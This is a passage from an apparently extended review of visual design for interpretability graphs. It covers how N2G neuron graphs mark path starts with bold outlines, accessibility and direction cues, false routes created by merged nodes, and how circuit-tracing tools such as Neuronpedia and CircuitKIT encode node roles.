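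Zooming out causes problems whether or not borders shrink with the drawing. If they shrink, a bold border of 4.5 pixels and a plain one of 1.5 become 1.5 and 0.5 pixels at one-third scale. Screens typically show a half-pixel line as a fainter line, so a difference in thickness starts to look like a difference in shade. If borders stay the same thickness, they gradually cover the shrinking nodes. A graph that people will view at several scales needs a second cue for path starts, or a minimum size for the nodes.

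Dark fills can hide a dark border. The Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, the main international standard for accessible websites, have a rule for this kind of case. Parts of a graphic that people need in order to understand it must have a contrast ratio of at least 3:1 with adjacent colours. The ratio is

(*L*₁ + 0.05) / (*L*₂ + 0.05)

where *L*₁ is the relative luminance of the lighter colour and *L*₂ that of the darker, on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white. Pure red has a luminance of about 0.21, so its contrast with a black border is 5.3:1. Pure blue has a luminance of only 0.07, which gives 2.4:1 and falls short. N2G's exact shades vary with its brightness scale, but this is an awkward result for its colour scheme, because many path starts are blue.

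Readers can judge a border's thickness only if they can see both its edges. The same black border has the maximum contrast of 21:1 against a white page, so it arguably passes the rule. But against a dark blue fill, its inner edge fades and a bold node may just look slightly larger. A paler fill or a thin white ring between the fill and the border would fix this. The rule covers only colour contrast, so a border can satisfy it and still be too thin to look bold.

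The guidelines also forbid using colour as the only visual means of conveying information. About one man in 12 and one woman in 200 of northern European descent have a colour-vision deficiency, usually affecting reds and greens. Red and blue are a fairly safe pair for most of them, but some forms of deficiency make red look much darker than it does to others, so a strongly activating token could look weak. Border width doesn't depend on hue, which is an advantage for these readers and for anyone who prints the graph in black and white. Gopal excluded colour-blind participants from his analysis, so his experiment cannot confirm the benefit for them.

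### How lay readers misjudge shading

Even readers with normal colour vision do not read a shade simply as a number. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, showed 50 online workers 150 short sentences from reviews, with a red background of varying strength behind each word. A deeper red meant the word had mattered more to a model judging whether the review was positive or negative. The workers rated one word per sentence from 1 to 7 for how important they thought it was to the model. The researchers assigned the shades at random, so a word's shade was the only evidence of its importance.

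Shade had by far the strongest effect on the ratings, so people broadly understood the display. Ratings also rose with word length, perhaps because longer words had larger coloured areas, but fell beyond about eight letters. Words in short sentences and emotionally strong words got higher ratings, and ratings drifted upwards over the session. A word's rating depended partly on how its shade ranked within the sentence, which suggests that people were comparing shades with one another rather than with a fixed scale.

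The workers' comments show how their own opinions affected how they interpreted the colours. One gave a red full stop only a 3 because they could not see why punctuation would matter. Another wrote that the model "probably didn't even notice" a name with very pale shading, treating a low score as no score.

The effects of word length, sentence length and drift reappeared when 25 German speakers rated sentences in a fact-checking task. Word length also had an effect in a third study, which used 60 people and importance scores calculated from a real model. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023) later used Wikipedia sentences and found that a word's neighbours also influence how important laypeople think it is.

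Schuff and colleagues tested two alternative displays in the third study. The first put a bar for each word in a separate area, with a fixed top and bottom, so that long words no longer got more colour. This removed the effect of word length, but people still judged words relative to one another, which the researchers had not expected. The second kept the colours but adjusted them to cancel the errors that a statistical model predicted. This removed the drift over time, but replaced the original distortion from word length with a different one.

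These results probably apply at least partly to shaded nodes too. If nodes stretch to fit their labels, a node labelled "everybody" has a larger blue area than an equally important one labelled "all", so a reader may think it matters more. Equal-sized nodes would avoid this, and a small bar or a printed number would be safer than shading. A bold outline is less prone to these errors because it shows a category, but readers may also judge it relative to neighbouring nodes. If every node in a graph has a bold outline, readers have no plain one for comparison and may not realise that the outline means anything.

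### Does a bold outline suggest its own meaning?

The evidence so far concerns what readers see. Daniel Moody's *The Physics of Notations* (2009) sets out a theory from software engineering that addresses whether they can guess what a mark means. Moody complained that notation designers put most of their effort into the concepts and choose the graphics as an afterthought, usually without giving reasons. He proposed nine principles for making a notation "cognitively effective", meaning that people can process it quickly, easily and accurately.

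Kasperski (2026), in *A New Visual Notation For The Design Of Deep Neural Networks*, applies the theory to diagrams of a model's layers and the connections between them. Following Moody, he defines a visual notation as a set of symbols, rules for combining them and definitions of what they mean. He finds that neural network diagrams have no standard notation and that one symbol can stand for several concepts. This suggests that readers of neuron graphs can't count on a shared convention either, though he studies a model's structure and not what makes a neuron fire.

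Three of Moody's ideas matter most for a node's outline. The first is *perceptual discriminability*, which means that people can easily tell different symbols apart. It depends on "visual distance", the number of channels on which two symbols differ and the size of each difference. A node with a bold outline differs from a plain one of the same colour on only one channel, by a few pixels, so their visual distance is small.

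*Redundant coding* increases that distance by showing the same fact in more than one way. For example, the start of a path could have both a bold outline and a different shape. Eidt and Feldhus's circuit graph uses both colour and node size to show the same amount. The drawback is that the second channel can no longer show a separate fact.

*Semantic transparency* is how clearly a symbol's appearance suggests its meaning. A drawing of a person is a transparent symbol for "user", but a plain rectangle could stand for almost anything. Moody also warned of symbols that suggest the wrong meaning, which are worse than arbitrary ones because a reader may not think to check the legend.

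Tests with novices support the idea that designers are poor judges of transparency. Caire, Genon and colleagues, including Moody, ran five related studies in 2013 on i*, a notation for describing what people need from a software system. Symbols designed by novices were almost 300% more transparent to other novices than the existing ones, and novices also designed more transparent symbols than experts did. These symbols represented concepts such as goals and tasks, and it may not be possible to draw "the earliest token of a sufficient sequence" as clearly.

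Other researchers have found Moody's principles hard to apply consistently. Harald Störrle and Andrew Fish tried them on a common type of software diagram in 2013 and concluded that they were neither precise nor comprehensive enough for an objective analysis. Dirk van der Linden and Irit Hadar later reviewed 70 applications of the theory and found that designers of new notations typically gave few verifiable details. For example, increasing visual distance is a reason to make the outline thicker or add a second cue, but the theory gives no threshold for how much distance is enough.

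The principles still help in predicting what an unexplained bold outline would suggest. *Guidelines for Effective Usage of Text Highlighting Techniques* (Strobelt, Oelke and colleagues, 2016) notes that bold type is a familiar way to highlight text, so "important" is a likely guess. "Strong" is another, since one of Gopal's participants said that the thickest edge "obviously implies a stronger relationship". Another participant took dotted lines to suggest uncertainty. Nobody had told them that the lines had these meanings, and neither comment was about where to start reading.

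Guessing that a bold outline means "strong" would be particularly misleading in a neuron graph, because neurons do vary in activation and the fill already shows it. A dashed outline would be no better if readers took it to mean that a token was doubtful. Non-experts will probably notice a bold outline if the nodes are large enough and most of the others are plain, and they will probably be able to read it separately from the fill. They will need a legend or label to know that it marks the start of a path.

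## How can a graph show where a path starts and which way it runs?

To read a neuron graph, a person has to find the first word of a path and then follow the arrows in the right direction. N2G marks the first word with a bold outline and the direction with ordinary arrows. Other diagrams mark starting points differently, but each of those methods would cause some difficulty in a neuron graph.

| Mark | Where readers may have met it | Difficulty in a neuron graph |
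|---|---|---|
| Bold border | End points in business process diagrams | Some readers have learned the opposite meaning |
| Different shape | Rounded boxes in flowcharts | Flowcharts use the same shape for the end |
| Arrow from nowhere | Automata diagrams in computer science | Newcomers may think a word is missing |
| Text label, such as "start" | Mazes and board games | A graph with 20 starts needs 20 labels |
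| Position at the left or top | Written English | Short paths start in the middle of the drawing |
| Numbers | Assembly instructions | A word can be first in one path and second in another |

Position alone can show a path's start and direction in only some neuron graphs. N2G sorts tokens into layers by their distance from the activating token. If the activating tokens are in the right-hand column, a two-token path starts one column to the left and a three-token path starts two columns to the left, so the left edge holds only the starts of the longest paths. In the "except" graph, every path has two tokens, so position would be enough, at least for people used to reading from left to right.

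A node with no arrow leading into it must start a path, because every stored sequence has to begin somewhere, so the bold outline on "everyone" repeats what the arrows already show. The outline adds information only when a node has an arrow leading into it and can also start a path. A designer could outline only those few nodes, which would make them stand out, or label them "can also start here". But the other starts would then be marked only by their lack of incoming arrows, which newcomers may not think to look for.

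### What other diagrams have taught readers

An automaton is a simple abstract machine that reads symbols one at a time and accepts or rejects the sequence. In the usual diagram, a short arrow from empty space points to the state where the machine starts, and a double circle marks each state where it may accept.

N2G's trie is a kind of automaton that reads tokens backwards. A standard automaton diagram would mark "except", where the software starts, with an arrow that comes from no other node, and "everyone", where it can stop, with a double circle. A computer science student who read the bold outline as a double circle would correctly identify where the software can stop, but would start reading at the wrong end.

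Business process diagrams create a similar risk for a different group of readers. They show the steps of a procedure, such as approving an invoice, and most follow BPMN, a standard maintained by an industry consortium called the Object Management Group (OMG). OMG's *Business Process Model and Notation* (2014) describes BPMN as the de facto standard, intended for direct use by the people who design, manage and carry out processes. Many readers with no training in machine learning could therefore know its conventions from work.

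OMG's *BPMN Working Draft*, an early version of the standard, defines a start event as a small circle with a single thin line and no arrows leading into it, and an end event as a circle with a single thick line and no arrows leading out. The current version keeps this convention, which is the reverse of N2G's, so a reader who applied it to the "except" graph would take "everyone" for an end.

The confusion would probably be limited, because BPMN events are small circles with open centres, while N2G nodes are coloured and contain words. A bold node in N2G also usually has an arrow leading out, which a BPMN end event can't have, so a careful reader might notice the conflict and check the legend, though this is untested.

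There is also little evidence that BPMN's own borders are easy to understand. *Analysing the Cognitive Effectiveness of the BPMN 2.0 Visual Notation* (Genon, Heymans and Amyot, 2011) found that BPMN's designers chose the symbols using common sense, intuition and imitation of existing practice. Experiments on BPMN have mostly tested other things. *Using Secondary Notation to Improve the Cognitive Effectiveness of BPMN-Models* (Stark and Esswein, 2017) collected 74 questions from eight articles reporting experiments. Participants had to answer all of them by looking at a diagram, and about three quarters required them to search the tasks and follow the flow between them. The elements they had to look for also included pools (areas showing who does what), gateways (branching points) and messages, but not start or end events.

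BPMN's wide use suggests that people can learn what thin and thick borders mean, but it is weak evidence of whether they could guess. Stark and Esswein advise against giving border thickness or style any extra meaning in BPMN, because the notation already uses both to tell events apart. The same advice would apply to a neuron graph that used a thick border for both path starts and, say, the node the reader has selected.

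### Do readers follow lines in the right direction?

In 2009, Danny Holten and Jarke van Wijk compared ordinary arrows with five other ways to show direction. One line tapered from a wide start to a narrow end, another curved clockwise, and the other three changed along their length from dark to light, light to dark or green to red. The tapered line clearly performed best on speed and accuracy, according to a 2010 follow-up by Holten, Isenberg and colleagues, *Performance Evaluation of Tapered, Curved, and Animated Directed-Edge Representations in Node-Link Graphs*.

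The 2009 experiment also tested combinations of cues, such as a line that was both tapered and curved, but these brought no significant gains. The researchers had expected the combinations to help and later suggested that the cues may have interfered with one another. Redundant coding, which adds a second cue for the same fact, may therefore not make that fact easier to read.

In the follow-up, 27 people looked at random graphs of 60 to 135 nodes and judged whether they could get from a green node to an orange one in exactly one step. The participants included a nurse and an administrator, and six were unfamiliar with this type of graph. All had 50 practice trials, and a legend stayed on the screen. The curved lines bent most sharply near their start. The researchers thought this design might work better than the plain curve from 2009.

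| Line | Average time | Errors in 2,430 trials | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tapered | 1.81 s | 101 | 4.2% |
| Moving dashes | 1.92 s | 102 | 4.2% |
| Curved | 2.72 s | 248 | 10.2% |

*An Extended Evaluation of the Readability of Tapered, Animated, and Textured Directed-Edge* (Holten, Isenberg and colleagues, 2011) then tested 25 people on graphs of up to 280 nodes. Tapered lines were again the fastest to read, averaging 1.32 seconds, and people were most accurate with moving dashes. Lines made of repeated ">" symbols were the slowest to read and the least accurate, though accuracy was still at least 93%. *Visual Network Analysis in Immersive Environments* (2025), a survey of network displays in virtual and augmented reality, reports the same order for three-dimensional graphs.

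Neither follow-up included ordinary arrows, so the evidence against them comes mainly from the 2009 experiment. In a 2014 eye-tracking study by Rudolf Netzel, Michael Burch and Daniel Weiskopf, tapered lines again did better than arrowheads, but only slightly.

In *Design principles for origin-destination flow maps*, Jenny, Stephen and colleagues (2016) found the opposite. They recruited 215 people online, about half of them with a bachelor's degree, and showed them maps of movements between places, with thicker lines for larger movements. Participants had 30 seconds to view a map and count the lines of a given size that ran to or from one place. About half saw arrowheads and the rest saw tapered lines.

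| Question | Correct with arrowheads | Correct with tapered lines |
|---|---|---|
| Outgoing lines, first map | 51.4% | 42.5% |
| Outgoing lines, second map | 31.1% | 20.2% |
| Incoming lines, third map | 51.4% | 14.2% |

Between 88% and 92% of participants, depending on the map, also preferred the arrowheads. Jenny and colleagues suggest that tapering is hard to see on long or thin lines, and that incoming lines are a particular problem because they are narrowest where they arrive. They also say that the lines in Holten's experiments were all about the same length, but in the 2011 experiment long lines were four times as long as short ones. Still, people in that experiment read long lines more accurately with moving dashes than with tapering, which gives some support to the idea that tapering suits short lines better.

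Thickness is probably the more important difference, because a tapered line uses it to show direction and becomes harder to read when thickness also shows an amount. *Visualising Geographically-Embedded Origin-Destination Flows* (2019) presents the conflicting results together and cites another comparison of flow lines, by Koylu and colleagues, who recommend choosing a style to suit the task.

Ordinary arrows look like the best choice for a small neuron graph. The main problem with arrowheads in the 2009 experiment was that they overlapped, and Holten and colleagues accept that arrowheads can work in very simple graphs. In the "except" graph, arrowheads may well overlap around the red node, but every arrow there points inwards, so a reader who can make out one can work out the rest. In denser graphs, software can move the arrowheads along their lines to keep them apart. Binucci, Didimo and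 colleagues developed and tested this method in *Placing Arrows in Directed Graph Layouts* (2022).

People are also used to arrowheads. Jenny and colleagues examined 97 published flow maps, and all of those that showed direction used arrowheads. Tapering could mislead newcomers, who may read a thick line as a strong connection. Moving dashes are even riskier. One participant in the 2010 study worried that they would suggest something flowing over time, which in a neuron graph would encourage the mistaken idea that "everyone" sends a signal to "except".

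The evidence on curves is also mixed. Xu and colleagues found in 2012 that people read straight lines faster and more accurately, but Jenny and colleagues got better results with curves on all three maps where they compared the two. On one map, 79.3% answered correctly with curves and 67.0% with straight lines. The results may differ because Xu and colleagues gave every line in a graph the same curvature, while Jenny and colleagues arranged each curve by hand to avoid overlaps. It therefore makes sense to draw straight arrows in a neuron graph and bend one only when it would otherwise run through an unrelated word.

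### A word can start one path but not another

Even with clear arrows and a well-chosen start mark, it can be unclear where a path starts. The outline marks a single node, but whether that node is a valid start depends on the whole path, and the node may belong to several paths.

The following example is invented, but it follows from N2G's merging rule. Suppose a neuron fires on "bank" after "river", but fires on "shore" only after "sandy river". N2G stores the two sequences backwards, on separate branches:

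```
bank
└── river        END

shore
└── river
    └── sandy    END
```

In the drawing, the two "river" nodes merge because both are one step from the activating token. One of them was joined to an end node, so the merged node gets a bold outline:

```
[sandy] ──> [river] ──> bank
                   └──> shore

[ ] = bold outline
```

A reader who starts at the bold "river" and follows the lower arrow will wrongly conclude that "river shore" is enough to make the neuron fire. N2G has already ruled this out, because it would have tried "river shore" during pruning before it restored "sandy".

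The mistake is only in the drawing, so it doesn't affect Foote and colleagues' accuracy scores, which come from testing the trie. BPMN avoids this problem by not allowing arrows into a start event.

Merging can also attach the beginning of one sequence to the end of another. Suppose five stored sequences share "river" in the middle but have different first and last words. The merged drawing contains 5 × 5 = 25 routes from a first word to a last word, but N2G stored only five of them. The neuron may fire on some of the other 20, but the drawing doesn't show which.

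Research on edge bundling has dealt with a similar problem. Bundling draws lines that run close together as one thick strand, which reduces clutter but makes it harder to see which nodes each line connects. *Edge-Path Bundling* (2021) measures this ambiguity as the share of apparent connections that are false. An equivalent measure for a neuron graph would be

*ambiguity* = *false sequences* / *all sequences the drawing implies*

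The "river" drawing implies four sequences: "river bank", "river shore", "sandy river bank" and "sandy river shore". Only "river shore" is false, because "sandy river bank" contains "river bank", so the ambiguity is 1/4. For the five sequences with a shared middle word, the ambiguity could be as high as 20/25, or 0.8. Software could calculate an upper limit on each graph's ambiguity by treating every untested sequence as false, and warn the designer when a graph merges too much.

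*A Task Taxonomy for Edge and Trail Bundling* (2026), which draws on 102 papers, concludes that earlier discussions overstated what readers can do with bundled drawings and that bundling makes some tasks impractical. Merging nodes probably also makes it impractical to find out exactly which sequences make a neuron fire.

The drawing also omits the gaps left by ignored tokens, such as the one between "everyone" and "except". If N2G had stored "river", then any one word, then "bank", the drawing would still show "river → bank", even though the neuron may not fire on "river bank".

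Foote and colleagues' description also doesn't make clear how these gaps affect merging. In this version, "river" is two places before "bank" but one place before "shore". The drawing has two "river" nodes if N2G counts depth before removing the ignored tokens, and one if it counts afterwards.

A designer could easily show gaps by putting an ellipsis on the arrow, as in "river … bank", or a small grey dot for each ignored word. Either takes up little space but adds an entry to the legend.

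### Splitting the merged nodes

The start marks compared earlier all attach to a node, so none of them would fix the "river" graph. A free arrow or a "start" label on the merged "river" node would mislead readers just as the outline does.

One alternative is to put the mark on the arrow. A dot at the tail of "river → bank" could mean that a path can start there, while "river → shore" would have no dot. This works for the example but fails for some longer sequences. Suppose "shore" needs only "sandy river" before it, but "bank" needs "old sandy river". Both paths use the arrow from "sandy" to "river", but only the path to "shore" can start at "sandy".

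Splitting the merged node is more reliable. The drawing would then have a bold "river" leading to "bank", and a bold "sandy" leading to a separate, plain "river" and then to "shore". Every route from a bold node to an activating token would be a sequence that N2G stored. When five sequences share a middle word, splitting raises the number of nodes from 11 to 15, a modest increase that removes up to 20 false routes.

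The drawback is greater in larger graphs, where many sequences may share several words. Repeated words could also confuse newcomers, who may wonder how one "river" differs from the other. N2G's drawings can already repeat a word at different depths, so this problem wouldn't be entirely new.

Two nodes can safely stay merged if they have the same word and the same possibilities before it, including whether a path can start there. For example, if "river mouth" also makes the neuron fire, "mouth" and "bank" can share a "river" node, because neither path needs a word before "river". The "river" before "shore" has to stay separate because it needs "sandy" before it. Computer scientists use the same principle to compress dictionaries without adding words that don't exist.

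Under this rule, merging creates no false routes, and a bold outline has the same meaning for every arrow that leaves the node.

### Showing one path or phrase at a time

If a designer keeps the merged drawing, the software can highlight a complete path when the reader points at a word. Pointing at "shore" would highlight "sandy", "river" and "shore" and fade "bank". The highlighting has to use the stored sequences. If it followed the arrows instead, pointing at "bank" would also highlight "sandy", which isn't needed in that sequence. Two sequences run through "river", so when the reader points at it, the software should show them one after the other.

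There is some evidence that highlighting helps people trace paths. As Holten and colleagues describe it, Ware and colleagues tested animated lines that radiated from a starting node in large, crowded graphs. People followed paths and found reachable nodes faster and with fewer errors than they did with no highlighting, so this doesn't show that movement works better than a simple change of colour. The tasks also concerned only whether nodes were connected. A reader of a neuron graph needs to know which connected words are enough to make the neuron fire, and faster tracing won't help if the software highlights the wrong path.

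Highlighting also doesn't work on paper, and readers who never point at a node see only the misleading merged version. Touchscreens generally have no equivalent of hovering, so a tap has to select a path and keep it highlighted until the reader chooses another. Small nodes are hard to tap, and the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines set a minimum target size of 24 by 24 pixels, with some exceptions. They also require everything on a page to work from a keyboard, and they require a way to pause moving dashes that start automatically and last more than five seconds. There seems to be no published test of touch or keyboard highlighting in neuron graphs.

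Listing example phrases beside the graph avoids most of these difficulties. For the "river" neuron, the list might read:

- "river bank": fires
- "sandy river shore": fires
- "river shore": does not fire

The third line corrects the mistake that the merged drawing encourages. Producing it would take almost no extra work, because N2G already runs the model on these shorter, insufficient phrases while pruning and could save the results. An ellipsis in a phrase can show where N2G ignored a word.

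For a neuron with two or three sequences, the list is arguably clearer than the graph and could replace it. For a neuron with hundreds, the list can include only some, and choosing just the most readable phrases would make the neuron's behaviour look tidier than it is. A mix of strong, weak and failed examples would be fairer.

The list can also control the highlighting. If each phrase is a button, choosing "sandy river shore" highlights only that path. Buttons work with a mouse, a finger or a keyboard, and screen readers can announce them, which is much harder to arrange for nodes scattered across a drawing. The phrases also remain on a printed page, where the highlighting is lost.

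## How do circuit-tracing tools mark the roles of nodes?

Tools for drawing attribution graphs mark a node's role mainly by its shape and position, whereas N2G uses fill colour and a bold outline. In Ameisen and colleagues' interface, circles represent features, squares represent prompt tokens or possible outputs, and diamonds represent error nodes. A bold black outline there means that someone has pinned the node, which copies it into a smaller diagram. A reader who learned from N2G's neuron graphs that a bold outline marks the start of a path would misread it.

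Several public tools use this interface or borrow from it. In May 2025, Anthropic released the method as free software, along with a version on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring models' features (Anthropic, *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025). Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues describe the software in *circuit-tracer* (2025) and say they want it to be accessible "regardless of technical experience". By August 2025, people had made over 7,000 graphs on Neuronpedia (Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, *The Circuit Analysis Research Landscape*, 2025).

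### The layout of the full graph

The standard example comes from Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues' *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". They wanted to know whether the model first works out that Dallas is in Texas or has memorised the answer.

In the full graph, the prompt runs from left to right along the bottom, and the model's layers run from bottom to top. Each feature appears above the token where it is active, at the height of its layer. A feature that is active at two tokens appears twice. The possible outputs are at the top, above the last token, so "Austin" appears above "is", even though it would come after "is" in the sentence.

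| Node role | Shape | What it stands for | Arrows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Square | One token of the prompt | Out only |
| Feature | Circle | A feature active at one token | In and out |
| Error node | Diamond | What the auxiliary model failed to reproduce at one token and layer | Out only |
| Output | Square | A token the model might produce next | In only |

Inputs and outputs have the same shape, so the reader has to tell them apart by how high they sit in the graph. The software includes enough outputs to cover 95% of the probability, up to ten. Ameisen and colleagues usually needed fewer than three.

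This layout uses position well, because a node's horizontal position shows where in the text it belongs and its height shows how far through the computation it comes. Newcomers should find the horizontal direction easy because it looks like a sentence. The vertical direction needs a caption, since readers have no reason to assume that higher means later in the computation.

Long prompts push the columns close together. For prompts of more than 16 tokens, Neuronpedia has an "Expand" button that spreads the columns out and lets the reader scroll sideways (Lin, 2025, *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*). The extra space encodes no information, but it makes nodes easier to see and select.

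A node with no incoming arrow marks the start of a path in a neuron graph, but not always in a circuit-tracing graph, where both input tokens and error nodes lack incoming arrows. Ameisen and colleagues say error nodes "pop out of nowhere". A newcomer who traces a path back to an error node, drawn as a diamond, has reached the limit of the method, not the start of the model's reasoning.

### A fourth shape for attention

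Attribution graphs originally had no nodes for attention. Ameisen and colleagues illustrate this limitation with the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which a model should complete with "Sally". The graph has arrows from the earlier "Sally" to the output "Sally", but it doesn't show why the model attended to the earlier word. The reason is presumably that the word followed "Aunt".

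For one small model, Qwen3-1.7B, Neuronpedia now offers graphs that include attention, using an extension by the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) announced them in April 2026 in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, with a new version of the Dallas graph. Attention features are triangles and the other features are still circles. According to Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*, when a reader selects a triangle, a side panel lists the pairs of features that contributed most to the model's attention from one position to another. In the Sally example, this list should bring "Aunt" into the explanation.

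The triangle is a sensible choice for researchers, who need to see quickly which nodes have this extra panel. Shape had almost no effect on which nodes Gopal's participants noticed, but telling a triangle from a circle is much easier than spotting a triangle among many nodes. However, nothing about a triangle suggests attention, and because people read the graph upwards, they could mistake an upward-pointing triangle for an arrowhead.

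### From hundreds of nodes to six boxes

Most readers outside the field will see only a small diagram that someone made from the full Dallas graph by pruning, pinning and grouping, and each of these steps hides some information.

Even the full graph is incomplete, because it shows only active features. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for well-known names suppress "can't answer" features. The model answers a question about Michael Jordan partly because these "can't answer" features are inactive, but the graph doesn't show them by default. Ameisen and colleagues found them by comparing prompts about Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin".

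**Pruning** removes the nodes and arrows with the least influence on the output. The software first takes the absolute value of every arrow's weight and rescales the arrows into each node so that they add up to 1. If *A* is the table of rescaled weights, the influence of every node on every other is

*B* = *A* + *A*² + *A*³ + …

where *A* covers direct arrows, *A*² covers paths of two arrows, and so on. In a tiny invented graph, suppose "Austin" gets 0.6 of its input from a Texas feature and 0.4 directly from "Dallas", while the Texas feature gets 0.9 from "Dallas" and 0.1 from an error node. The influences on "Austin" are:

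- "Dallas": 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.94
- Texas feature: 0.60
- error node: 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06

The software keeps the smallest set of top nodes that reaches a chosen share of the total (1.60 here). The defaults are 80% for nodes and 98% for arrows, according to the *circuit-tracer* page on PyPI. "Dallas" alone reaches only 59%, so the software also keeps the Texas feature and removes the error node. In real graphs, pruning typically leaves about 10% of the nodes and 0.2% of the arrows.

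Ameisen and colleagues pruned the graph for one acronym prompt at four settings. Their completeness score measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from features and tokens still in the graph. Everything pruned counts as unexplained.

| Pruning threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

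The default threshold seems a reasonable compromise for researchers, who can adjust it and see what reappears. Newcomers would probably find the 27-node version clearest, although it explains the least. The shapes and colours wouldn't show how much each version explains, so designers should print the score beside the graph.

**Pinning** marks the nodes a reader chooses for the small diagram. Hanna and colleagues describe the interface as having four panes. Clicking a node in the pane that shows the whole graph fills two others, one with the node's strongest inputs and outputs and one with example texts that activate it. Holding Ctrl or Cmd while clicking pins the node to the fourth pane, where the reader builds the diagram.

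The person pinning nodes chooses what the diagram leaves out. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately omit "boring" but necessary parts, such as features for "this is a math problem" when the model is doing a sum. They do not measure how much of the model's behaviour the remaining nodes explain, so the completeness scores above don't apply to the finished diagram. Choosing nodes is also slow. In *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*, which grew partly out of work on the Dallas graph, a researcher describes printing out activations and annotating them by hand over several days.

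**Grouping** then merges pinned nodes into supernodes, usually by hand, though *LLMs can annotate attribution graphs* describes a way to give the job to a language model. For the Dallas prompt, the main routes in the result look like this:

```
capital ──> say a capital ──┐
                            ├──> say Austin ──> Austin
Dallas ───> Texas ──────────┤
   └────────────────────────┘
```

The upper route prepares the model to name a capital, and the middle route supplies the state, Texas. The lowest route is a shortcut from "Dallas" that skips Texas. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the model reasons in two steps and also uses the shortcut.

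A box can hide differences between the features it groups. In the Michael Jordan diagram, the supernode for Jordan and other celebrities includes a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to "Michael Jordan". Ameisen and colleagues included it because it was relevant to that prompt. That choice is defensible, but a reader can't tell from the label that the feature is there. Boxes also differ in how many features they contain. In the diagram for the "DAG" acronym, "say D_" stands for six features and "say _A" for one.

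Grouping also removes the meaning of position, since users can drag the boxes anywhere. Ameisen and colleagues warn under one diagram that positions do not correspond to tokens unless noted. A reader who has learned from the large pane that left means "earlier in the sentence" has to ignore that rule in the small one.

The number of steps can also mislead, because it depends partly on the auxiliary model. For the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", one type of auxiliary model gave a path of seven features that all stood for Copenhagen, while the type that Ameisen and colleagues prefer collapsed them into features in layer 1. A newcomer counting arrows to see how long the model "thought" would get very different answers for the same model and prompt.

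Lindsey and colleagues call their diagrams "highly distilled and subjectively determined simplifications", but the evidence for the Dallas diagram is fairly good. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the "say a capital" features barely changed, and the model output other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California ones, it output "Sacramento". Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues found both the Texas step and the shortcut in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model. On Neuronpedia, Lin suppressed the Texas supernode and got "Albany", the capital of New York.

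These tests support the main arrows, but the diagram describes only one prompt and isn't a general account of how models store geography. It is also one of the successful cases. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### Other tools, other encodings

*Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) introduced CircuitKIT, which draws larger parts of a model instead of features. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool of the same name that draws features in an interface meant to be simpler and easier to extend than Neuronpedia's. ELIA is the tool Eidt and Feldhus tested on students. N2G is in the table for comparison.

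| Tool | A node stands for | Marks for role or type | Marks for amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| N2G | A token | Red or blue fill; bold outline for a path start | Brightness for activation or importance |
| Anthropic's interface and Neuronpedia | A token, feature, error or output | Shape and position | Colour in the side lists for arrow strength |
| CircuitKIT | An attention head, a layer's block of neurons, or one neuron | Colour for component type | Node size for attribution score; arrow opacity for edge score |
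| CLT-Forge | A feature or a cluster of features | No key in the paper's main text | No key in the paper's main text |
| ELIA | A feature | Neither colour nor size | Node size and colour for activation; arrow thickness for influence |

Colour shows something different in almost every row. It shows a category in CircuitKIT and an amount in ELIA, so someone who moves between them has to read it differently. Even a single paper can use one colour in two ways. Ameisen and colleagues highlight example texts in orange to show how active a feature is, but in their charts of suppression experiments, an orange outline marks the nodes where they expected an effect.

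Size is more treacherous, because it shows an amount in both CircuitKIT and ELIA, and a reader may not notice that the amounts differ. CircuitKIT's standard methods compare two prompts. In the simplest of them, the score of an arrow from component *u* to component *v* is

*s*(*u* → *v*) = (*x* − *x*′) · *g*

where *x* and *x*′ are the activations of *u* on the two prompts, and *g* is how sensitive the result is to changes in the input of *v*. Suppose a researcher pairs the Dallas prompt with the same sentence about Oakland. A component that prepares the model to name a capital, whichever state it is in, should behave much the same on both prompts. Then *x* − *x*′ is close to zero, and so is the score. CircuitKIT would draw that component small or leave it out, although "say a capital" is one of the main boxes in the Dallas diagram. Neither drawing is wrong. CircuitKIT answers the question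 of what makes Dallas different from Oakland, and the attribution graph covers everything that led to "Austin".

In ELIA, larger nodes are more active, but newcomers will probably assume they are more important. Ameisen and colleagues have evidence that activation is a poor guide to importance. On 20 prompts, they switched off each feature in turn and measured how much the model's output changed. A feature's total influence in the graph predicted the change best, followed by the weight of its direct arrow to the output, and then its activation. If a tool for non-experts uses node size, influence is a better thing for it to show than activation. ELIA shows activation with both size and colour, which makes it easier to see but also easier to mistake for importance.

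The tools also draw arrows differently. CircuitKIT fades weak arrows and ELIA thins them, and readers can easily interpret both as "weaker". In CLT-Forge, users can draw arrows between clusters before the software tests them, so an arrow may show a researcher's hypothesis rather than a measured connection. Dashed lines for untested arrows, explained in the legend, would prevent that confusion.

### Outlines that record what a person did

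The outline is the clearest example of a mark that can help researchers but confuse everyone else. In Anthropic's interface, clicking a node gives it a magenta outline 1.5 pixels wide, and pinning gives it a black one of 1.8 pixels. A node that is both clicked and pinned gets a magenta outline of 2.3 pixels. The widths are similar, so users have to tell the outlines apart mainly by colour. None of these outlines represents anything about the model.

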